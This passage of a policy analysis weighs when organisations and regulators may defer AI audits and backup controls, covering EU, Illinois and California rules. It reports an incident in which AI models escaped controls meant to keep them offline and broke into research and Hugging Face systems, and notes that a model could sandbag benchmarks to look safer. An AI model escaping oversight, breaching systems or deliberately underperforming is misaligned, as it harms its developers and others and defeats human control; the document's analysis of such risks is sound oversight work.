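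One score cannot describe both systems properly, so an organisation can rate each system twice, once for the harm a wrong answer could do before anyone notices and once for the harm an outage could do before staff can take over. The first rating determines how thorough the audit should be, and the second determines how fast a standby has to start. The hospital's triage system would get a high rating for errors at any hour. Its rating for outages might be low on a weekday afternoon with ten nurses on duty and high at three in the morning with two, so the hospital should choose a standby that starts fast enough for the night shift.

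## The case for deferring a control, premise by premise

An organisation may know how much auditing and backup its AI systems need and still not want to pay for them this year. Deferring a control means postponing it until a stated date or trigger and relying on lighter controls in the meantime. If the organisation sets neither a date nor a trigger, it has dropped the control, even if it calls this a deferral.

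The argument for deferral has five premises:

1. The risk is small at present, or something limits the loss.
2. The organisation could reverse the harm.
3. Lighter controls are enough for now.
4. The control will be better or cheaper later.
5. A trigger will end the deferral before the risk grows too large.

Deferral can be justified even if some of the premises fail. The drafting firm can reasonably postpone an audit that will never get cheaper, because it loses so little by going without. A tiny risk of irreversible harm may be worth running for a few months. But waiting is hard to defend if the risk is large, nothing covers the gap, or nothing ends the wait. A manager who is 90% sure that each of these three problems is absent should be only about 73% sure that all three are, assuming the doubts are unrelated.

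### The waiting rule

An organisation should wait only while:

saving from waiting > expected loss during the wait

The expected loss from deferring a control is the harm it would have prevented during the delay. The hospital's audit costs about $150,000 and should prevent $640,000 of harm a year. If the audit will be $50,000 cheaper next year, the expected harm from waiting would exceed the savings after about four weeks. Even if the hospital needs a new audit every year, skipping this one would save only the $150,000 fee, far less than the $640,000 of harm it should prevent.

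The drafting firm, by contrast, would gain by skipping this year's audit. Its supplier will probably change the model within a year, and any later audit would then have to start again, so skipping this one saves the full $20,000 and gives up only $4,000 in benefit.

### A small risk and a reversible harm

The drafting assistant is an example of a small risk because staff edit every letter, and even a serious hidden flaw would cost the firm an assumed $50,000 a year.

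An organisation without an audit has to judge the risk from its own tests, which may have missed the flaw. Wu's personal assistant looked healthy on every automatic indicator during failures that lasted up to 60 days. Anyone estimating its risk from those indicators would have concluded that it was very reliable.

Limiting the loss is safer than relying on a low estimate of its probability. If a shop's chatbot can issue at most 100 refunds a day of up to $50 each, its refunds can't cost the shop more than $5,000 a day, whatever is wrong with the model. Ordinary software that the model cannot change has to enforce the limit. Telling the model "never refund more than $50" is not enough, because it might not follow the instruction.

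This premise is easier to establish for failover. Staff notice outages and providers publish records of them, so a year of data gives a fair idea of how often a service will fail. The organisation is more likely to misjudge how much it has come to depend on the service.

Some harm is also easy to undo. A firm can send a corrected letter, and a benefits office can pay arrears. The office can only repay families it can identify, but good logs largely solve that problem. If the office keeps each application and a record of which version of the system decided it, it can rerun a year's 20,000 decisions through the corrected system and contact everyone whose result changes. It still can't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime.

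Outages usually do less lasting damage than hidden errors. A shop, for example, can answer questions a day late. The hospital can't defer either control on the grounds that the harm is reversible, because a patient may die if the system ranks her too low or if it stops and nobody ranks her.

### Whether lighter controls are enough

Human review, sampling and monitoring catch many errors at a fraction of the price of an audit, but the hospital can't count the checks it already has as a reason to wait. The $640,000 already allows for them, because it is based on a 40% chance that the audit finds a flaw they missed.

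The hospital can count new checks when deciding whether to defer the audit. Suppose a nurse runs 200 pairs of invented patients through the triage system every month, with the patients in each pair identical except for their sex. If this caught half of the flaws an audit would catch, waiting a year would mean forgoing $320,000 instead of $640,000. To justify waiting for a $50,000 discount, the new checks would have to catch more than 92% of those flaws. Checks that thorough would more or less amount to the hospital's own audit, and it would still have no independent evidence to show a patient who did not trust its figures.

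For failover, the lighter control is usually a paper procedure. But in the earlier example, over 90% of the standby's value came from one long outage that overwhelmed the nurses, so a hospital that wants to postpone its standby needs a plan for that kind of outage. It might agree with a neighbouring hospital to divert ambulances after the first two hours, which could cost very little until it was needed.

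### Waiting for a better or cheaper control

Auditing AI is a young field, and an early buyer may pay a high price for methods that auditors will soon replace. There are few qualified auditors, and many of the standards they might test against do not exist yet.

But auditors will not enter the field if every customer waits. The European think tank interface made this argument about the Code of Practice for frontier developers. It wanted outside assessment to be the default, partly to give new evaluators enough certainty to enter the market. A single hospital can fairly reply that building an industry is not its job, but a government or a large group of buyers can't, because its decision to wait could itself keep audits scarce and expensive.

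The prospect of a better audit next year is also a weak reason to skip one now, because the hospital can buy both. Suppose it will use the same triage system for three years. This year's audit has a 40% chance of finding a serious flaw. Next year's audit will cost $100,000 and have a 60% chance, and it will find anything this year's would have found.

| Choice | Harm prevented over three years | Fees | Net benefit |
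|---|---|---|---|
| Audit now only | $1.92 million | $150,000 | $1.77 million |
| Audit next year only | $1.92 million | $100,000 | $1.82 million |
| Audit now and next year | $2.56 million | $250,000 | $2.31 million |

A single audit later is slightly better than a single audit now, but doing both is much better. If the hospital could afford only one audit, waiting would be reasonable on cost alone, although more patients would be harmed in the first year.

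Redundancy is different because an organisation may have to redesign a finished system to add it. A company can easily add a second supplier to a chatbot that sends each request to a model over the internet. A carmaker would find it much harder to give a finished car a second computer with its own power supply and control of the brakes, and could hardly do it at all for cars already on the road.

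Late changes range from simple ones, such as the filters NATS added, to expensive ones, such as the corrections to Ariane 5. Neither case shows how much it costs to add a standby to a finished design, because both systems already had one. An organisation should therefore get an estimate from an engineer who will not be selling the standby.

Suppose a standby would cost a hospital $100,000 to include in the original design and $300,000 to add later. If there is a 20% chance that the hospital will ever need the standby, waiting costs $60,000 on average (20% of $300,000), which is less than building it now. Building now is cheaper if the chance is above one in three. These figures leave out the harm from any outage before the standby is ready, which counts against waiting.

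The hospital may be able to defer the standby and still limit the cost of adding it later. It could spend $10,000 now on software that can send requests to either of two systems, and store the list of waiting patients outside the triage program. If this reduced the price of adding the standby later to $120,000, the average cost would be $34,000, the lowest of the three.

### Setting the trigger

A trigger is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that ends the deferral. It has to fire early enough for the organisation to put the control in place before the risk passes the acceptable limit.

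Suppose a supplier decides that its triage system should not rank more than 40,000 patients a month without an audit. Use doubles every four months, and an audit takes eight months to arrange and finish. Use will double twice in that time, so the supplier has to order the audit when the system reaches 10,000 patients a month. If it waited until 40,000, the system would be ranking 160,000 patients a month by the time the auditor reported.

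The general formula is:

trigger level = limit × ½^(time to put the control in place ÷ doubling time)

| Control | Time needed | Trigger if use doubles every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account with a second supplier | 1 month | 79% of the limit | 84% | 94% |
| Audit | 8 months | 16% | 25% | 63% |
| Audit that runs four months late | 12 months | 6% | 13% | 50% |

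The time between checks also matters. If the supplier checks its figures only every three months, it may notice the trigger up to three months late. If the audit takes eight months and use doubles every four months, the supplier would need to act at about 15% of the limit instead of 25%.

The obvious objection is that organisations ignore triggers. The managers who would have to pay for the control often decide whether the condition has been met, and a condition such as "when the system becomes important" makes it easy to argue that it hasn't. New York's employers had the same freedom to decide how much weight their hiring software carried. A number that an outsider can check, such as patients ranked per month, is harder to dispute. It also helps to decide beforehand what happens if the audit is late. The supplier could commit to taking on no new hospitals once it passes 40,000 patients a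 month until the auditor reports, which would give its sales staff a reason to want the audit done.

A deferral can become unsafe for reasons other than growth. Under the European Commission's Code of Practice, frontier developers choose trigger points for light tests throughout a model's life. They can base these on time, computing power used in training, stage of development, user access or the model's abilities, such as using outside tools. Poor results can lead to a full risk assessment. Developers also have to forecast when one of their models will exceed the highest risk tier that any of their models has already reached. A developer could use such a forecast to decide when to book outside evaluators, months before any test result would show the need.

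When harm is irreversible, incidents alone are a poor trigger for ending a deferral, because someone has to be hurt before the organisation acts. Near misses are a better trigger. For example, the hospital could end its deferral if nurses override more than five in every 1,000 rankings, since each override may have caught an error that a tired nurse would have missed. It should also set a date when the deferral ends regardless, in case nobody is counting the overrides.

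### Europe postpones its high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act would have imposed its duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring software, from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have begun. The postponement covers outside assessment where the Act requires it, but also much cheaper duties, such as keeping logs.

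Legislators postponed the duties mainly because the tools for complying with them, including the official technical standards, were not ready. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested these standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Member states were also slow to set up the authorities that supervise makers. Legislators concluded that keeping the original date could raise costs significantly.

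This is good support for the premise that a control will be better later. A maker that paid for an assessment in August 2026 might have had to repeat part of it once the standards appeared. The claim that the saving exceeds the harm has less support. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports a Commission estimate that the new timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, as part of a yearly total. The Commission did no separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical.

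If the duties would have prevented $640,000 of harm a year per system, as in the hospital example, and a euro were worth a dollar, the harm from about 110 to 320 such systems would cancel that saving. Most high-risk systems are less dangerous than hospital triage, and most of the duties don't involve an outside audit, so the real number is probably higher. But many European employers, banks and public bodies might use high-risk AI, and the saving is too small for legislators to assume that the harm doesn't matter.

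The Commission originally proposed that the duties start six months after it confirmed that standards or other suitable tools were available for listed uses, and twelve months after for products. The dates legislators eventually adopted would have been the latest possible start dates. SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted to link the start to the standards, but CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* described the result as a "moving target" for businesses. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* (2026), Parliament's committees rejected the conditional start because it created unacceptable uncertainty. The Council, which represents national governments, also preferred fixed dates.

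The proposed trigger depended on whether makers were ready to comply, not on how much harm their systems were doing. If harmful errors had doubled while the standards were still late, the duties would not have started any sooner. Fixed dates have the same weakness, but companies can plan for them if they believe the dates will hold. Legislators have already postponed the start once, at the last moment, which rewarded companies that had not prepared. If the standards are still unfinished in late 2027, legislators could use the same argument to postpone again.

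Industry groups mostly welcomed the delay, and Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, considered it reasonable. The consumer organisation BEUC and several campaign groups objected. The EDPB and EDPS (2026), two EU data protection bodies, accepted that the Act was hard to put into practice but worried about postponing core protections while AI was changing so fast. They asked legislators to consider keeping the original timeline for some duties, such as transparency. Postponing only the duties that depend on missing standards would be a better policy, since a maker can keep logs without waiting for a standard.

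The exemption for systems already on the market is a more lasting problem. A maker that lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the duties start can keep selling the same design without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but for a private employer's hiring software, the delay could become a permanent exemption. Makers therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and to avoid major improvements afterwards. Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the data protection bodies had objected to exempting existing systems as early as 2021. The exemption may matter less for AI than for other products because suppliers redesign AI systems so often.

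The same law contains a much narrower deferral. Companies whose AI generates text, images, audio or video have to mark the output as artificial. Those with systems on the market before 2 August 2026 received four extra months to adapt them, until 2 December. New systems received no extra time, so the deferral did not allow a new product to launch without marking its output.

### When the Code of Practice excuses outside evaluation

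Frontier developers that sign the Code of Practice agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risks, such as helping someone carry out a biological attack or a large cyberattack. Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's text allows two exceptions.

One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to the risk in question. The new model has to meet three conditions:

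1. The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant, state-of-the-art lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference between the models that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

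The developer must allow a wide enough safety margin for missing information and measurement errors.

The reference model must meet conditions too. It must either have been on the market before the Commission published the Code's safety chapter in July 2025, or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these developers. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this when the model is the developer's own. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

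This exception makes sense for a slightly cheaper version of a well-tested model. It is less convincing when the reference model was released before July 2025, because such a model can qualify even if no outsider ever evaluated it. The comparison also relies on lightweight benchmarks, and a model that deliberately underperforms on them could look safer than it is.

Small increases could also add up. If a developer released ten successors, each 3% more capable at a dangerous task than the one before, the last would be about 34% more capable than the original. On a strict reading, the Code prevents this, because a model that skipped part of the full assessment has not completed it and so cannot be the reference for the next one. However, this rule is not explicit in the text. According to the European Commission, signatories have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the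 Code consistently. The taskforce would be a sensible place to settle the question.

If the reference model loses its status, perhaps because researchers discover a new danger in it, the developer has six months to find another one or complete everything it skipped. A model whose use doubles every four months would be used almost three times as much by then. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers must act when a risk becomes unacceptable, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model. But a developer that has lost its grounds for calling a model safe may not yet know whether the model's risk is unacceptable.

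The other exception applies when a developer fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. The developer must have started looking early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and have promptly notified any evaluators it identified. Evaluators qualify if they have significant expertise in the risk, technical skill and experience in testing models, and suitable information security. They must also agree to protect any confidential information they need. If the search fails, the developer must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but it does not have to delay the release.

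This clause is close to the exemption that interface had recommended, which would apply after a four-week search, but interface wanted it to be the only exemption. The clause is nearer to a true deferral than the exception for similar models is. Outsiders may still test the model after release, because developers must generally give enough independent evaluators free access to its most capable versions, including ones with few safeguards. The clause sets no date for another search, although the duty applies again with the next full risk assessment.

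A developer could abuse the exception by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. Twenty business days is a short time for a small nonprofit to free up staff, and an evaluator who needs deep access may turn down an offer that excludes it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by requesting information from developers, so the AI Office could ask to see the terms the developer offered and the evaluators' replies.

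## Whether audits of the leading AI developers can wait

Whether audits can wait is hardest to decide for frontier developers, because their models could do the most harm but auditors have the least experience with them. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer that can't find a qualified outside evaluator may still release its model. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, whether or not auditors are ready.

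### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the yearly outside audits it requires start a year later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that California and New York already had safety and reporting rules for large developers, but neither required such audits. The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers.

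A company needs an audit only if it meets two conditions. It must have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (100 trillion trillion), counting any later fine-tuning. It and its affiliates must have had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year.

The revenue condition exempts small firms from audits, but it would also exempt a start-up that raised billions of dollars from investors and trained a very capable model before it sold anything. The start-up would still have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents. If its revenue first passed $500 million during 2028, it would meet the revenue condition on 1 January 2029, and the audit duty would begin 90 days later, on 1 April.

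The Act covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm spread across many separate incidents, such as a chatbot giving harmful medical advice to a million people.

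From January 2028, each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it manages these risks. The framework covers matters such as the capabilities that the developer treats as dangerous, the safeguards it then adds, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with this part of the Act and reports on:

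- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and how to improve
- the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior staff in charge and given them enough power
- the auditor's methods, the information it reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest

The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain the redactions as far as it safely can. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

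The developer and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, pays it and can hire a different one the next year, much as factories did under Gujarat's old system. Illinois also does not pay anyone to recheck a sample of the auditor's work.

A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million for each later violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. An audit that tests the developer's claims in any depth might cost $1 million or more, so skipping the first one could cost no more than doing it. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

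### An audit of compliance

The main weakness of the Illinois audit is that the auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework, not whether the framework is any good.

A developer's framework might promise extra safeguards once a model can complete 90% of a set of tasks related to biological weapons, even though independent experts think 50% would already be dangerous. If its model scores 60%, the developer can release it without adding safeguards and still comply with the framework. A more careful rival might set its threshold at 40%, score 45%, and release its model a week before the promised safeguards are ready. The rival's audit report would look worse because it broke its own commitment, even though its model may well be safer.

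Developers therefore have a reason to write weak or vague frameworks. The Act limits this a little by making them publish and justify any material change within 30 days, so outsiders can see when a company lowers its standards. This requirement doesn't help when a framework was weak from the beginning, because there is no change to disclose.

Auditors can get closer to the real question in two ways. First, they must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which requires some judgement of quality. Second, the part of the Act they audit forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so they could arguably check whether a claim that a model is low-risk fits the test results. But the Act excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith, so a cautious auditor might only confirm that the claim had some basis.

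*SB 813* (2026), a state bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes two proposals from June 2026 that go further. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal law, would have government-licensed auditors check large developers twice a year and also judge whether their frameworks and safeguards were adequate. Anthropic proposed that outside evaluators publish a review of each developer's risk report, including whether they disagree with its overall assessment of each risk.

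An opinion on adequacy would be far more useful to the public, but it requires the auditor to decide how much risk is too much, and there is no agreed answer. One solution would be to keep the legal penalties for compliance breaches, which are easier to prove, and let auditors publish an opinion on adequacy that carries no penalty. If three auditors in a row said that a developer's threshold was too high, legislators would have evidence to act on.

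### The case for waiting

Business groups have made the most detailed case that auditing isn't ready. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, TechCA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association called the current AI auditing system "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for such complex work. They wanted auditors to have certified expertise, owe a duty of confidentiality and face consequences for poor work.

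The complaint about standards is fair. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but none exist specifically for frontier AI. The Transparency Coalition wants mandatory audits, yet its *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes NIST's voluntary 2023 guidance as the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk.

However, the groups wrote their letter to oppose a bill that would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state, report their findings properly and avoid certain conflicts of interest. A critic who thinks auditors need more supervision could have asked for a stronger bill.

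Anthropic used to hold a less urgent version of this view. In 2024 it expected the law to eventually require some form of third-party testing, but said that companies, governments and academics first needed to build a prototype and learn from it. That supports starting with modest audits rather than waiting for somebody else to work out the standards, because auditors learn what a standard should contain partly by doing audits.

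The shortage of auditors is small in absolute terms. If Illinois covers the 5 to 15 companies expected to fall under the EU's Code, and each $1 million audit takes four people six and a half months, the work would need between 11 and 33 full-time specialists. The UK's AI Security Institute already employs far more than that. Developers can outbid auditors for the same people, but finding 33 of them by 2028 does not seem impossible.

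Confidentiality is a harder problem. Illinois lets developers restrict auditors' copying and note-taking and require them to read documents on the premises. This protects secrets, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare what managers said in March with what the records show in June, and a second team would have difficulty rechecking the work. A reasonable compromise would be to let auditors take notes but keep them in a locked room at the developer's office.

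The burden on smaller firms is a weak objection to Illinois's version, since a $1 million audit costs a covered company at most 0.2% of its yearly revenue. The objection would be strong if a law covered every company building on a frontier model.

A better justification for waiting is that a bad audit can be worse than none. If legislators or customers relax because a developer passed a shallow check of its paperwork, the public may be less safe. New York's hiring audits show how easily a legal duty can produce reassuring documents that contain little information. The risk is greatest when readers can't tell how shallow the audit was, so the Illinois rule that auditors must describe their methods and evidence may turn out to be one of the most useful parts of the Act.

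### Building a profession

California has started to address the complaint that nobody supervises AI auditors. SB 813 and AB 1405 both became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' bill-tracking pages (*SB 813*, 2026; *AB 1405*, 2026).

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to act on choosing and regulating "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also set up working groups to identify standards. An earlier version gave the job to a new seven-member commission. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every industry that uses AI, and legislators dropped the commission. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry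 McNerney, calls the framework voluntary, so SB 813 helps developers find a credible auditor without requiring them to hire one.

AB 1405 is stricter about auditors. The agency must open a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only those on it may sell or carry out audits that the law covers. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An earlier draft would have banned them from working for the company for 12 months after an audit. The final digest mentions only a restriction during the audit, which is much weaker because an auditor can hope for a job while auditing the company and apply afterwards.

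Virginia's HB 797 only orders a study of whether a framework for independent AI verification organisations is feasible, which is less than its supporters suggest. The Transparency Coalition describes the bill as a step towards licensing auditors. The governor approved it on 8 April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) requires a report by 1 November 2026. The commission has to consider licensing only if it first recommends having a framework. Virginia would need another law before it could license auditors.

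| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Most of the Illinois Act, including incident reports; California's SB 813 takes effect |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois frameworks and audits; deadline for California to act on verification organisations |
| 1 January 2029 | California's register, and its ban on unregistered auditors |

Illinois will require audits a year before California's register of auditors has to open. That order is awkward but probably better than the reverse, since a register would be of little use if nobody had to hire the auditors on it. The Californian agency will also learn from the first Illinois audits which kinds of misconduct and conflict of interest occur.

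### The case for acting now

Anthropic's position has changed a lot since 2024. In a June 2026 essay quoted by the California committee, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that once-abstract risks were now "clearly here". He compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that qualified third parties should test the most powerful models for loss of control and for the ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons or to automate AI research. He also wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the Illinois bill.

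In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and other campaign groups asked for mandatory, independent audits. They argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what the companies allow, and pointed to the summer's incidents.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the best-documented of these incidents. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models escaped controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. The main model involved was one that OpenAI never planned to release.

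An auditor who examined only OpenAI's public products would never have looked at that model. This is a strong argument against tying audits to product launches, since a developer may use its most capable models internally for months before releasing them, or never release them. Illinois partly addresses this by requiring frameworks to cover internal use and large developers to send the state a summary of their internal risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The auditor can check that they did so.

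The Act's incident rules are narrower. Most categories of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The July incident would probably have been reportable only if the models had used deception to get round OpenAI's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company's lawyers could dispute whether each of these conditions was met.

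METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated how the models had behaved and published their own report on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the incident. They did this without a register, a licence or generally accepted standards. Investigating one known incident is much easier than auditing an entire company, and OpenAI had agreed to the investigation. Still, their work suggests that outsiders can do something useful before the profession matures.

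Conflicts of interest are another reason to start audits soon. A developer that tests its own model has to decide whether to delay a product it has spent enormous sums on, while its rivals keep working. Even honest staff may give the model the benefit of the doubt. An outside auditor with some protection from pressure by the client is less likely to do so.

The same conflict affects what companies say about regulation. In October, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the leading bill in Congress and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. That is one journalist's reading of a draft, but it fits poorly with Amodei's essay four months earlier. Support for mandatory audits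 from OpenAI or Anthropic is good evidence that large developers can afford them, but much weaker evidence that the audits would stop a company from doing something it wanted to do.

Miles Brundage, the founder of AVERI, and his colleagues have proposed assurance levels for audits. These levels address most of the practical objections, because auditors can begin with the limited audits they already know how to do, and a developer could have one in 2027. It is reasonable to postpone the deepest audits, since nobody knows how to do them yet, but postponing all audits for that reason would mean missing the errors that a limited audit would catch.

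### Is 2028 soon enough?

Whether audits can wait depends partly on how fast AI improves, and forecasters disagree widely about that. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). The update's forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. If they are right, the first compulsory audit may begin after the most important decisions about these systems have been made.

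*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported forecasts of much slower progress. The institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions, answered 2047. On that timetable, Illinois would have nearly twenty rounds of audits before AI reached that level, and starting late would matter much less.

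These groups were forecasting different things, so the gap between their forecasts is smaller than it looks, though still very wide. The institute polled its panel in April and May, before the summer's incidents. The AI Futures Project had newer evidence, but relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

A government doesn't have to decide which group is right. Suppose a sceptic sees only a 5% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, far below the project's range. If an extra $1 million audit in 2027 had a 1% chance of preventing a disaster should AI reach that level, the audit would pay for itself as long as the disaster would cost at least $2 billion (5% × 1% × $2 billion = $1 million). That is not an extreme figure, since Illinois already treats $1 billion of damage as catastrophic.

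A model can be dangerous without reaching either milestone. One that was excellent at breaking into computers but mediocre at teaching or accountancy would fail the institute's test and could still do a great deal of damage. OpenAI's models had reached neither milestone in July. The slower forecasts are therefore a reason to expect more time to improve audits, but they are weak evidence that the next few years will be safe.

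The usual case for deferring audits mostly fails for the leading AI developers. The possible harm is large and partly irreversible, and the lighter controls are mainly the developers' own tests. Better audits will probably come, but a basic one can be done first. Illinois has set an end date for its delay, which is a stronger commitment than a promise to act when auditors are ready, but the date will not move up if models improve faster than legislators expected. A better rule would have brought the audits forward if, say, a developer's own tests showed that a model had passed one of the danger thresholds in its framework.

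### What Congress may add

Federal law could bring audits forward or make them stricter. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, basing it on one part of their earlier draft. It would require large frontier developers to have independent audits. Its requirements vary with the developer's size, and its sponsors wanted national standards to avoid rules that differ from state to state, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed the bill.

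Trahan has since revised the bill, and two other bills now compete with it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared all three on 4 December, when none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones, and each would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | Main difference |
|---|---|
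| Revised FRONTIER Act | Least prescriptive; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies; developers are liable for some unintended actions by their models |

Government evaluators would solve the problem of who pays, but recruiting enough experts would again be difficult. The MONITOR Act's approval system applies before release, so a dangerous model that a developer keeps for its own use might never need approval.

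None of the bills is certain to take effect before Illinois's audit requirement. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if the president signed it at the end of January 2027, they would begin at the end of July 2028, seven months after the Illinois requirement. Illinois lets a developer follow federal rules instead of the state's, but only if the state confirms that the federal rules include independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent. Congress could still override the state law directly.

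The fastest change may come from the White House, where a body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, Hashim and colleagues report. That is a year before Illinois requires it. The order would give auditors their first customers, and it removes much of the reason to debate whether to begin. But a company can meet a hiring deadline by signing a contract. The public will learn more from what the auditors may see, whether they can judge if a company's safeguards are adequate, and what they can publish.

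### When the model is the danger

Failover keeps a service running, which is the wrong aim if the model is causing the harm. If a model starts breaking into other companies' computers, a hot standby running the same model could continue the attack. The developer needs a way to stop the model safely and, if customers depend on it, an earlier model to replace it.

To stop a model safely, staff have to halt every running copy, cancel the passwords and keys the model could use, and lock away its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They also need to keep the logs, or nobody will be able to work out what happened. After the July incident, OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights and paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold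 in late August. The company reported significant costs and delays to its research. But stopping an internal model does not cut off any customers, so a developer needs no standby for it.

The hard part is deciding to stop soon enough. OpenAI now expects the staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Failover usually works the other way, with the people on duty wanting good evidence before they disturb a working service. Pausing by default makes sense here because a false alarm is relatively cheap. If a training run used 10,000 processors at $3 an hour each, a needless two-hour pause would waste $60,000 of computing time. Sixteen such pauses would cost about as much as one $1 million audit.

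Even 30 minutes may be too long for software that can try thousands of things in that time, and OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown automatic in severe cases. Automatic shutdown still depends on detection. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face, but before the incident it had not applied its existing monitoring to those tests. The shutdown controls also have to run on separate systems, because a model that can break into its developer's infrastructure might reach controls on the same network.

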